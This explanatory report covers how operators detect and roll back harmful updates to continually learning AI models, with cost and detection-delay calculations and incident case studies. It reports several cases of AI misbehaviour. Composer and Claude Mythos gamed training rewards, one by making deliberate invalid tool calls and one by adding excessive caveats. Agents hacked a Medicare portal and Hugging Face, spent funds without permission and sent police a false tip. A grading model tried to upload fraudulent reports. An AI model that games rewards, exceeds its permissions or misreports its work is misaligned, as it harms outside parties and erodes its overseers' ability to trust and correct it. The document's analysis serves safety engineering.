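An operator can combine these options by restoring the good checkpoint at once, which ends the exposure window, and deciding later whether replay or unlearning would recover enough to justify the work.

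### Unlearning again and again

One unlearning operation might be an acceptable repair, but a model that updates several times a day could need many, and the evidence on repeated unlearning is discouraging. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and then applied five unlearning methods to a long series of requests. Each request covered a random 1% of the training data in one set of experiments and a whole class of images in another.

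When the requests were to forget random data, all five methods got worse as requests accumulated. Accuracy on the data to be forgotten, where lower means better forgetting, was on average about 33% higher at the last request than when a method handled a single request. When the requests were to forget whole classes, two methods kept removing each new class fairly well, but classes they had removed earlier came back, even though the model never saw those images again. A check straight after each removal would have missed this. With SalUn, one of the two methods, the problem affected most of the classes from about the 35th request to the 60th.

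Shi and colleagues trace both failures to the fact that different requests tend to push the weights along some of the same directions. In their simplified linear model, each request multiplies any displacement along a shared direction by at least 1 + ρ, so n requests multiply it by at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ. Here ρ is positive if the push to forget outweighs the push to retain. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, 48 requests would multiply the displacement by more than 10. A model can't keep working under such growth, so later steps must either shrink, which leaves new data only partly forgotten, or counteract earlier steps, which restores data forgotten earlier. In the experiments, the steps did shrink as forgetting got worse.

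Unlike a continually learning model, the classifiers learned nothing new between requests, and nobody yet knows whether new learning would ease the problem or worsen it. For now, an operator has good reason to reserve unlearning for rare cases and to retest everything it has ever removed, not just the latest item. Restoring a checkpoint remains exact however many times the operator does it, provided the operator has kept the right copy.

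### How many copies to keep

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so saving every update takes about 96 terabytes for ten days and about 3,500 for a year. The optimizer state can be larger than the model. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these averages add 8 terabytes per copy, which brings ten days of complete copies to 480 terabytes.

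At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing those ten days of copies would cost $9,600 a month, a small sum for a company that trains trillion-weight models. A full year of complete copies would cost about $350,000 a month, so an operator would probably delete some of the older ones. If it keeps only every tenth checkpoint, a rollback may also discard up to nine good updates made before the fault.

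A full set of recent checkpoints also helps the operator find the bad update. If a test can detect the fault, and the fault persists once it appears, the operator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the first faulty checkpoint, and repeat. This finds the bad update among 49 in at most six tests.

Copying the files usually takes up little of the time a rollback needs. At 10 gigabytes per second, copying 2 terabytes takes a little over three minutes, but OpenAI needed about 24 hours to complete its rollback of GPT-4o.

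Adapters take up far less storage than full copies of the main model. An adapter with a thousandth as many parameters as the main model takes up 2 gigabytes, so a year of adapters saved every five hours would fit in 3.5 terabytes. Adapters can also make a rollback more precise. If the operator trained a separate adapter for each task on the same unchanged main model, it can detach the bad one and keep the others.

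That advantage mostly disappears if each adapter was trained on top of the previous ones. Removing an earlier adapter then leaves the later ones with corrections for something that is gone, a mismatch similar to the one in Stewart's experiments. An operator who merges accepted adapters into the main weights, as Hoy and Celik's gate did, must also keep a separate copy of each to be able to subtract it. Adapters also limit how much an update can change, and some operators, such as Cursor with Composer, adjust all of the model's weights instead.

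### How often a rollback succeeds

Few researchers have measured how reliably rollback works in systems that keep acquiring new abilities. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a simulated robot arm. The arm had separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects, and each module could be updated. After a new version went live, the researchers introduced sensor noise, slow actuators, unfamiliar object positions or all three together. Monitoring software then had to detect the problem and restore the module's previous version.

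Across five runs of 48 attempts each, 191 of 240 rollbacks (79.6%) succeeded. The success rate varied little by type of disturbance, ranging from 78.3% to 81.7%. Qin and colleagues counted a rollback as successful if it restored "a safe, operational state", which is less than full recovery. The arm's success at its tasks recovered only partly, perhaps in part because restoring a module doesn't fix a noisy sensor.

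The paper lists several reasons a rollback path can fail, including corrupted state, mismatched dependencies, a trigger that comes too late, and the loss of the conditions for a safe stop. The new version can cause some of these problems. In one example, a grasping module succeeds more often after an upgrade, but it grips 40% harder and skips an object-alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on. Each grip stays within the safety limit, so the problem goes unnoticed until someone attempts a rollback.

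Before a new version goes live, Qin and colleagues test recovery by checking whether the old version still loads, whether the fallbacks still work and whether the monitor can still detect known failures. They estimated from the logs that the success rate would drop to 58.3% without this step, but they did not rerun the experiment to check.

Swapping a language model's weights may well succeed more than 80% of the time, since there is no moving arm to interrupt. But an agent halfway through a long task has open files, running tools and notes written by another version. The rollback success rate for such agents is unknown, and an operator can learn its own rate only by rehearsing rollbacks.

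### When the cause is still there

Even a perfect restore can fail a few days later if the model learns the same thing again. At Cursor, Composer twice found a way to score well without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In the first case, the training system discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

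The second episode took longer to develop and was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer was not penalised for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often useful, but the reward did not limit them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the share stabilised.

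In both cases the team describes correcting the reward, not returning to an earlier checkpoint. Returning alone would not have helped for long, because the old checkpoint would have faced the same reward and kinds of task, and training would have pushed it towards the same trick. Unlearning would have had no obvious target either, since the fault lay in how the system scored or filtered ordinary data, not in a particular bad batch. Correcting the reward and continuing to train keeps all the later learning, but users still encounter the habit until new updates gradually remove it. That delay is tolerable when the habit is asking too many questions, but much less so when the habit is dangerous.

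Anthropic combined the two remedies while training Claude Mythos Preview, before its release. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model began to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint without these habits, and changed the training environments (the simulated tasks in which the model earns its rewards) to prevent them from recurring.

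Finding every such cause can take far longer than loading a checkpoint. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Some flawed environments stayed in use too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An operator in the same position with a deployed model can switch off learning and serve the restored checkpoint as an ordinary frozen model until the repair is ready.

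## How long does a harmful update stay in use before it is found?

A saved checkpoint is of no use until someone notices that an update is harmful. The exposure window, from going live to full reversion, has four parts:

1. Appearance: the update does harm and leaves evidence that the operator could find, such as a complaint or a log entry.
2. Recognition: staff notice the evidence and conclude that the update is harmful.
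3. Decision: someone with the authority to do so orders a reversion.
4. Reversion: the old version replaces the bad one everywhere.

The detection delay is the time until the harm appears plus the time it then takes someone to recognize it. Timing each part separately helps because they need different remedies. For example, copying checkpoints faster does not get complaints read sooner.

### An alarm after 58 minutes

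The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day, and an update makes it harm the user in 1 conversation out of 10,000. If each case involves a different person, the update harms 10,000 people a day. One in 20 of them reports it, so the operator receives 500 reports a day. The operator has set an alarm to go off at 20 reports.

The alarm goes off after 20/500 of a day, or about 58 minutes, when the update has harmed about 400 people. If reverting it then takes a day, the update harms 10,000 more. An alarm that went off immediately would have prevented less than 4% of the harm, so this operator should work on reverting updates faster, or on a stopgap such as taking the model out of service.

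The update harms about 400 people before the alarm goes off because the alarm requires 20 reports and users report only one in 20 harms. This number doesn't depend on the amount of traffic or on how common the harm is. If the harm were ten times rarer, the alarm would take almost ten hours, but the update would still harm about 400 people first. A canary release would likewise spread those 400 over a longer period, and would reduce the number of people harmed mainly while the update is being reverted.

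The example is optimistic because it assumes that every report concerns the new fault, that some of the people harmed notice and object immediately, and that a single update caused all the harm.

### Telling a fault from ordinary complaints

Large services receive complaints even when nothing new is wrong. If this one normally gets 50,000 a day, an alarm set to go off after every 20 complaints would go off about every 35 seconds. To detect a harmful update that adds 500 complaints a day, the operator has to notice a 1% rise.

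Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Data arrive one after another, their pattern may change at an unknown moment, and the aim is to notice soon afterwards without raising many false alarms. One standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running score. Take a smaller service where 1% of conversations lead to a complaint when the model is healthy and 2% when it is faulty. The method works like this:

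- A complaint is twice as likely if the model is faulty, so each one adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score.
- A conversation without a complaint is slightly less likely if the model is faulty (98% against 99%), so each one subtracts about 0.010.
- If the score falls below zero, it returns to zero.
- If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the alarm goes off.

While the model is working normally, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to zero, although a run of chance complaints occasionally pushes it to the threshold. The average time between these false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, so an operator who wants a given average time sets the threshold at roughly the logarithm of that time.

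Once the model is faulty, the score rises by an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.010, or about 0.0039 per conversation. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the bad data from the good. It measures how strongly a typical observation from the faulty model points to a fault, and it is zero if the faulty and healthy models produce identical data. Dividing the threshold by the average rise gives the standard approximation:

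delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / KL divergence.

Both times are in numbers of observations. With one false alarm per million conversations, the delay is 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,500 conversations.

For the large service, each observation is one day's count of complaints. If complaints arrive independently at a normal rate of b a day and the fault adds a much smaller number s, the KL divergence is about s²/(2b), which here is 500²/100,000, or 2.5. An operator who accepts one false alarm a year then waits ln(365)/2.5, or about 2.4 days, for the alarm, by which time the update has harmed about 24,000 people instead of 400. The daily count normally varies by about 220, so 500 extra complaints in one day suggest a fault, and two or three such days in a row are strong evidence of one.

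Because s is squared, a fault that produces half as many extra complaints takes four times as long to detect. Making false alarms rarer adds much less delay. Allowing only one every ten years lengthens the delay from 2.4 days to 3.3.

Real complaints also rise and fall with weekends, news stories and changes to the product, which can easily hide a 1% rise. Sorting complaints by subject makes the rise easier to detect. If only 500 of the usual 50,000 complaints concern bad medical advice, and the 500 new ones all do too, the count for that subject doubles. But an operator who watches 1,000 subjects, each with one false alarm a year, will get almost three false alarms a day.

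### Harms that produce no timely complaint

A user who receives working code with a security hole in it may never notice the hole. If users reported only 1 harm in 2,000, the alarm in the first example would go off after four days, by which time the update would have harmed 40,000 people. Reports may be even rarer when the victim is someone other than the user, such as the owner of a website that an agent damages while doing what its user asked. The user is satisfied, and the owner may not know that a model was involved.

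Users like some kinds of harmful behavior, so a model that flatters them or encourages their bad ideas may get better ratings as it gets worse. More data doesn't help in this case, because staff will mistake a clear rise in approval for an improvement.

Other harms take time to appear, such as the results of poor financial advice or growing emotional dependence on the model. If the first reports came three weeks after the harm, the update in the example would have harmed 210,000 people before anyone complained. A model that updated every five hours would also have had about 100 more updates by then, so the operator would have to work out which update caused the harm.

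Slow drift is harder to catch than a sudden fault. Suppose 50 updates in a row each add 10 complaints a day, until the increase reaches the same 500. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, the KL divergence is 10²/100,000, or 0.001. The formula gives a delay of about 5,900 days, or 16 years, but the next update is due in five hours. Comparing every version with a fixed earlier one, as Lonkar recommends for gates, shows the whole rise. However, users and their requests also change over several months. To allow for this, the operator could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the earlier version and compare them with the other users over the same days.

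### A harm that users liked: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for instance for users' mental health.

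This was an ordinary release that staff trained, reviewed and launched, not a self-update. It is still a useful case because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal a continually learning model might well learn from.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

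Before the launch, staff ran automated tests of the candidate's abilities in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. They also ran safety tests, which mostly covered misuse by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching related problems.

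Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Part of the exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout | The window opens for the first users |
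| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches everyone | Appearance |
| Over the next two days | Staff monitor early use, internal signals and user feedback | Appearance and recognition |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night they change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) | Recognition and decision |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback | Reversion |
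| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete | The window closes |

The harmful update stayed in use for about five days for the first users and four for the last. Detecting the problem took more than half of that time. The decision to revert took hours at most, and the reversion took a day because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The new prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback began, so the worst exposure lasted three or four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not estimate how many of them the update harmed. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

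Two or three days is a short time in which to detect a harmful change that had scored well with users. OpenAI does not say which signal was decisive on the Sunday. The change in behaviour was large and sudden, which must have helped. If a self-updating model had reached the same behaviour through 50 small updates, each would probably have passed the same checks, and the change on any one weekend would not have looked unusual.

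Most of OpenAI's announced reforms strengthen its gate. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers' judgement, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned to improve its A/B tests and let volunteers try some updates early, in what it called an alpha phase. The company promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, which could shorten the detection delay because users who know about an update can connect odd behaviour with it. OpenAI accepted that its tests will not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems.

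### Three weeks of normal-looking complaints

Anthropic took longer to detect a problem in August 2025, when bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some responses worse without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users began reporting lower quality in early August, but staff found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. They began investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

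Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's dates for two of the bugs. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. The first bug was therefore live for about 30 days, most of them before the investigation began.

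The long delay fits the formula, because a fault that affects few requests barely changes the overall pattern of complaints, and staff may recognise it only once it affects more requests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The Decoder says the three faults sent requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into outputs, and chose lower-quality responses too often.

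For about ten days, Sonnet 4 had at least two of these bugs at once. An engineer who fixed one would still have seen complaints about the other and might have concluded that the fix had failed. The same could happen when a continually learning model receives several bad updates in a row. An operator may also blame the wrong part of the system. A team that expects faults to come from self-updates might have first tried restoring an old checkpoint, which would not have fixed Anthropic's bugs.

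### Evidence that nobody had read

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many cases in which their agents had acted on other organisations' systems without permission, mostly during training and testing. These cases are evidence of how slow detection can be, because the developers often had records of what the agents had done but took months to find the relevant ones. No self-update caused the incidents, so they don't indicate how often continual learning goes wrong.

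| What the agent did | When | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | Two to three months |
| Sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder (Anthropic) | 18 July | More than two months later | Over two months |
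| Gained access to an outside company's system during a security test (Anthropic) | January | August or early September | About seven months |

The Medicare case also shows a long gap between recognition and action. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. Only on 10 September did OpenAI email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient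 records. It apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the dates for the Philadelphia case. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), the tip was sent through a police website and never reached detectives because a filter removed it as spam. This limited the harm, but it also meant that no detective had reason to investigate the tip and complain. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip.

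Outsiders can still complain before the developer notices a problem. In July, an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

The security-test case in the table shows how a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August they discovered transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for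 signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These delays may overstate how slow detection is now. The companies found several of the cases only by searching old records with methods they had not used at the time. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had published happened in May or June, and that the company discovered or disclosed them months later. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluation and reinforcement-learning runs. Its most recent incident happened on 6 October and was public by 16 October. However, lists of disclosed incidents leave out any that nobody has found yet.

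Automatic monitoring of every conversation could also shorten the delay for a deployed model. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million conversations a day, a monitor that catches half of the 10,000 daily harms and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would raise 5,000 correct flags and 100,000 false ones a day. If the operator counts flags every hour and accepts one false alarm a year, the formula gives a delay of a little under two hours. The update would harm about 700 people in that time, compared with 24,000 if the operator relied on complaints. This works even if the monitor is often wrong about single conversations, as long as its error rate stays steady.

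But a monitor misses harms that it does not recognise. In one case Forlini describes, an OpenAI agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, and the model that graded its work marked some of the responses correct. In the incident of 6 October, the grading model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. An operator whose model keeps learning should therefore use a separate, frozen model as the monitor, so that a bad update cannot change both.

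## Which harms remain after the model has been reverted?

Reverting a harmful update stops the updated model from doing anything new, but it doesn't undo what the model has already done to people, companies and computers outside the operator's control. Lonkar notes that a rollback restores an agent's configuration but cannot undo its irreversible actions in the outside world. The harm that remains after a rollback is residual harm, and its extent depends largely on what the model could do while it was live.

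### Reversed, compensated or neither

An effect is reversible if someone can put things back as they were. It is compensable if nobody can do that, but money or help can make up for most of the loss. Some effects are neither. The same kind of act can belong in different columns, depending on the details:

| Effect | Reversible if | Compensable if | Neither if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by an agent | The bank can still cancel it, or the recipient returns the money | The operator refunds the owner | The owner lacked the money when it was urgently needed |
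| Deletion by an agent | A backup exists | Someone can recreate the data at a cost | The data was unique, such as family photographs |
| Disclosed information | Nobody has seen it yet | The owner can replace it, as with a card number | It is permanent, such as a medical history |
| Advice acted on | The user can cancel the decision | The loss is financial | The user missed a treatment that only worked early |
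| Injury | It heals completely | Money covers care and lost earnings | It causes lasting disability or death |
| Published text or code | Nobody has copied or used it | Users can correct it at a known cost | Untraceable copies stay in use |
| Copied weights | Every holder deletes the copy | The loss is only commercial | Outsiders keep running the harmful version |

Many effects in the second column still become residual harm, because someone has to find and reverse each case. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) discusses what this takes when an agent revises its own prompts, memory and tools. If a faulty procedure has spread through a company, staff have to identify every team that uses it, withdraw it, restore the work that depended on it and investigate any unauthorised actions. For public services and clinics, the paper recommends recording which version of a rule produced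 each decision and giving people a way to appeal. Otherwise, a benefits office could restore the old rules but leave in place every refusal made under the bad ones. The paper discusses agents with fixed weights, but a wrongly refused applicant is in the same position whether the fault was in a prompt or in the weights.

Some harms can also be reversed only for a limited time. Suppose a faulty agent deletes 100 files a day, and the owner keeps backups for 30 days. If the operator finds the fault within 30 days, the owner can recover every file. If it takes 40 days, the first 1,000 files are permanently lost. Deadlines for cancelling bank payments and time limits for treating patients work the same way. A longer detection delay can therefore make the average case worse as well as add new cases.

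To compensate someone for a loss, the operator has to know who suffered it and that the model caused it. A user who followed bad advice may not suspect that they lost anything or that the model was the cause.

### Withdrawn in 78 minutes

An incident in ordinary software shows how much repair work can remain after a fast reversion. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, has a sensor that runs partly in the core of Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection settings, which tell the sensor what behaviour to look for, skipped those stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks.

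At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a settings file that supplied 21 input fields to a sensor expecting 20. The sensor tried to read memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed. A bug in the automatic gate had let the file through. Staff had also trusted a stress test from March and four earlier releases of the same type, all of which had worked.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it, so computers that connected later were safe. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the fault had already reached about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

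Many of these computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired connection, so that it might download the file before crashing. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, for instance with a bootable USB drive, and an encrypted disk could also require a recovery key. Automated repair methods followed on 22 July. The repairs took days, although the exposure window had lasted little more than an hour. About 99% of Windows sensors were online by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

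A canary release would have prevented most of the crashes, because the fault appeared as soon as a machine loaded the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the same machines for those 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for settings files.

A language model that runs in its operator's data centre is easier to revert than Falcon was. Once the operator has switched its servers back to the earlier version, no user is running the bad one, and no user's computer needs repair just because it connected to the model. Models installed on phones, cars or robots are more like Falcon, because a bad update might stop the device from fetching the next one. So are agents that change files and settings on other people's machines, since those changes stay when the operator replaces the model.

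In other ways, the CrowdStrike failure was easier to deal with than a harmful model might be. The crashes were obvious, and all the machines had the same fault, so engineers could find one repair and automate it. An agent's mistakes may differ from customer to customer, and then someone has to investigate each one.

### Learning from a withdrawn version

A withdrawn version can still influence later models if its outputs become training data. OpenAI had a harmless case of this. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward used in training "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

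OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy but had started training before staff found the cause of the habit. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs contain the habit, some of those outputs become training examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the reward, so the old outputs may explain only part of the rise.

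Staff could search for goblins and filter them out of later training data. A filter doesn't help when the data shows no sign of the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this possibility in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, and named it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as owls.
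2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which is a copy of the same base model without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and wolves in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the most effective adapter size they tried.

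Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified version of their mathematical argument suggests why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small step d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student learns to copy the teacher by gradient descent on the squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own step is

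d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. So a small step of copying never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, a different J describes each of them and the guarantee no longer holds.

The restored checkpoint shares a base with the withdrawn version. If it later trains on conversations that the withdrawn version produced, hidden signals in the text could bring back the bad trait, even after staff have deleted every visible example of it. Another company's model, with a different base, is at less risk from these signals, though it can still copy any faults that are visible in the text.

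### How strong is the hidden signal?

Later experiments found that behaviors, as well as preferences, can pass in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher cheated at a chess game that it could not win fairly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

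These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the finished text. An operator can record such probabilities for its own models, but outsiders usually see only text. In a third experiment, the student learned from text alone. Its teacher was good at counting letters, and after training on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In all three cases the student acquired less of the trait than the teacher had.

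The effect can also last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each model trained on numbers generated by the one before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait on every prompt. An operator who checked only answers could therefore conclude too early that a trait had gone. The study used only three chains, two of them chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable data. Every generation also started from a clean copy of the base model, whereas a continually learning model builds on its previous state, so its traits might fade more slowly or grow.

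Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In their experiments it was strongest with adapters of intermediate size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo found it in a small model even when they trained all the weights, and also between models with different base models (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

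A shared base still made a large difference when the students learned from numbers. Tang and colleagues compared students with control students, whose training numbers came from a model without the preference. Among the small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. A shared base therefore strengthens the effect in some settings but isn't necessary.

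Training methods can weaken the transfer of traits from teacher to student. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student early in training for departing from the base model's output probabilities, then gradually removed the penalty. Their students learned mathematics from the worked solutions of teachers with a favourite animal. Across five models, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming that animal from 3.32 points to 0.85, while the gain in mathematical accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Rewording the prompts in the data was less reliable. After a rollback, an operator could try applying the same penalty with the restored checkpoint in place of the base model, though nobody has tested this.

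A simpler precaution is to exclude everything the withdrawn version wrote from later training, which requires version labels on stored outputs as well as memory notes. This precaution doesn't cover text that has already spread across the internet, or models that outsiders have trained on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several hundred papers and finds little evidence on how to repair such models or whether a repair lasts once learning resumes.

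### People who relied on the newer version

Reverting can also hurt users directly, because some will have come to depend on the version being removed. This dependence can be strong. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu. Although OpenAI was replacing an old model with a new one rather than reverting, users complained that their established ways of working no longer functioned, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake.

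GPT-4o had been available for more than a year, so people had much longer to get used to it than they would during an exposure window of a few days. But a continually learning model might pick up a company's code or a user's habits within those days, and its users would notice the loss after a rollback. OpenAI calmed the protests by bringing GPT-4o back, which an operator can't do with a version it reverted for being dangerous.

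Users' attachment to a version doesn't show that it was good for them. Some of the warmth that people missed in GPT-4o is hard to separate from the flattery that had led OpenAI to withdraw an update to the same model in April. Even a correct reversion can harm users by distressing them and interrupting their work. The operator can reduce these harms by explaining what changed and by keeping any harmless notes the model made about users' work. A pre-approval gate avoids these harms for every version it rejects, since no user has come to rely on that version.

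### Making actions easier to undo

One way to limit residual harm is to control how the model acts, so that fewer of its actions have permanent effects. For this purpose, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *GoEX*, a system that runs the actions a language model proposes, such as sending a message or changing a database. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to check the code beforehand, so GoEX lets the user review some actions afterwards and relies on two protections in case the user rejects the result.

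The first is undo, which works differently for each kind of system:

- For web services, GoEX pairs an action with a second one that reverses it. If the model posts a message in a workplace chat, the reverse action deletes that message.
- For databases, it can make a change provisionally and wait for the user to confirm or cancel it. Holding a change open can block other people's work, so the alternative is to complete it and prepare a command that reverses it.
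- For files, it saves earlier versions with Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes, and can return to them.

The second protection, damage confinement, is for actions that cannot be reliably undone. The user limits in advance what the model may do, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend spending limits, expiring permissions, and, for robots, emergency stops and speed limits, all kept where the agent cannot edit them.

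Limits of this kind cap the loss even if nobody knows what the next bad update will do. Suppose 10,000 agents can each spend at most $50 a day, and a harmful update stays live for two days. The agents can waste at most 10,000 × $50 × 2, or $1 million. This maximum rises the longer the update stays live, so limits work best with fast detection. The limits also block some useful actions, such as a legitimate $60 purchase.

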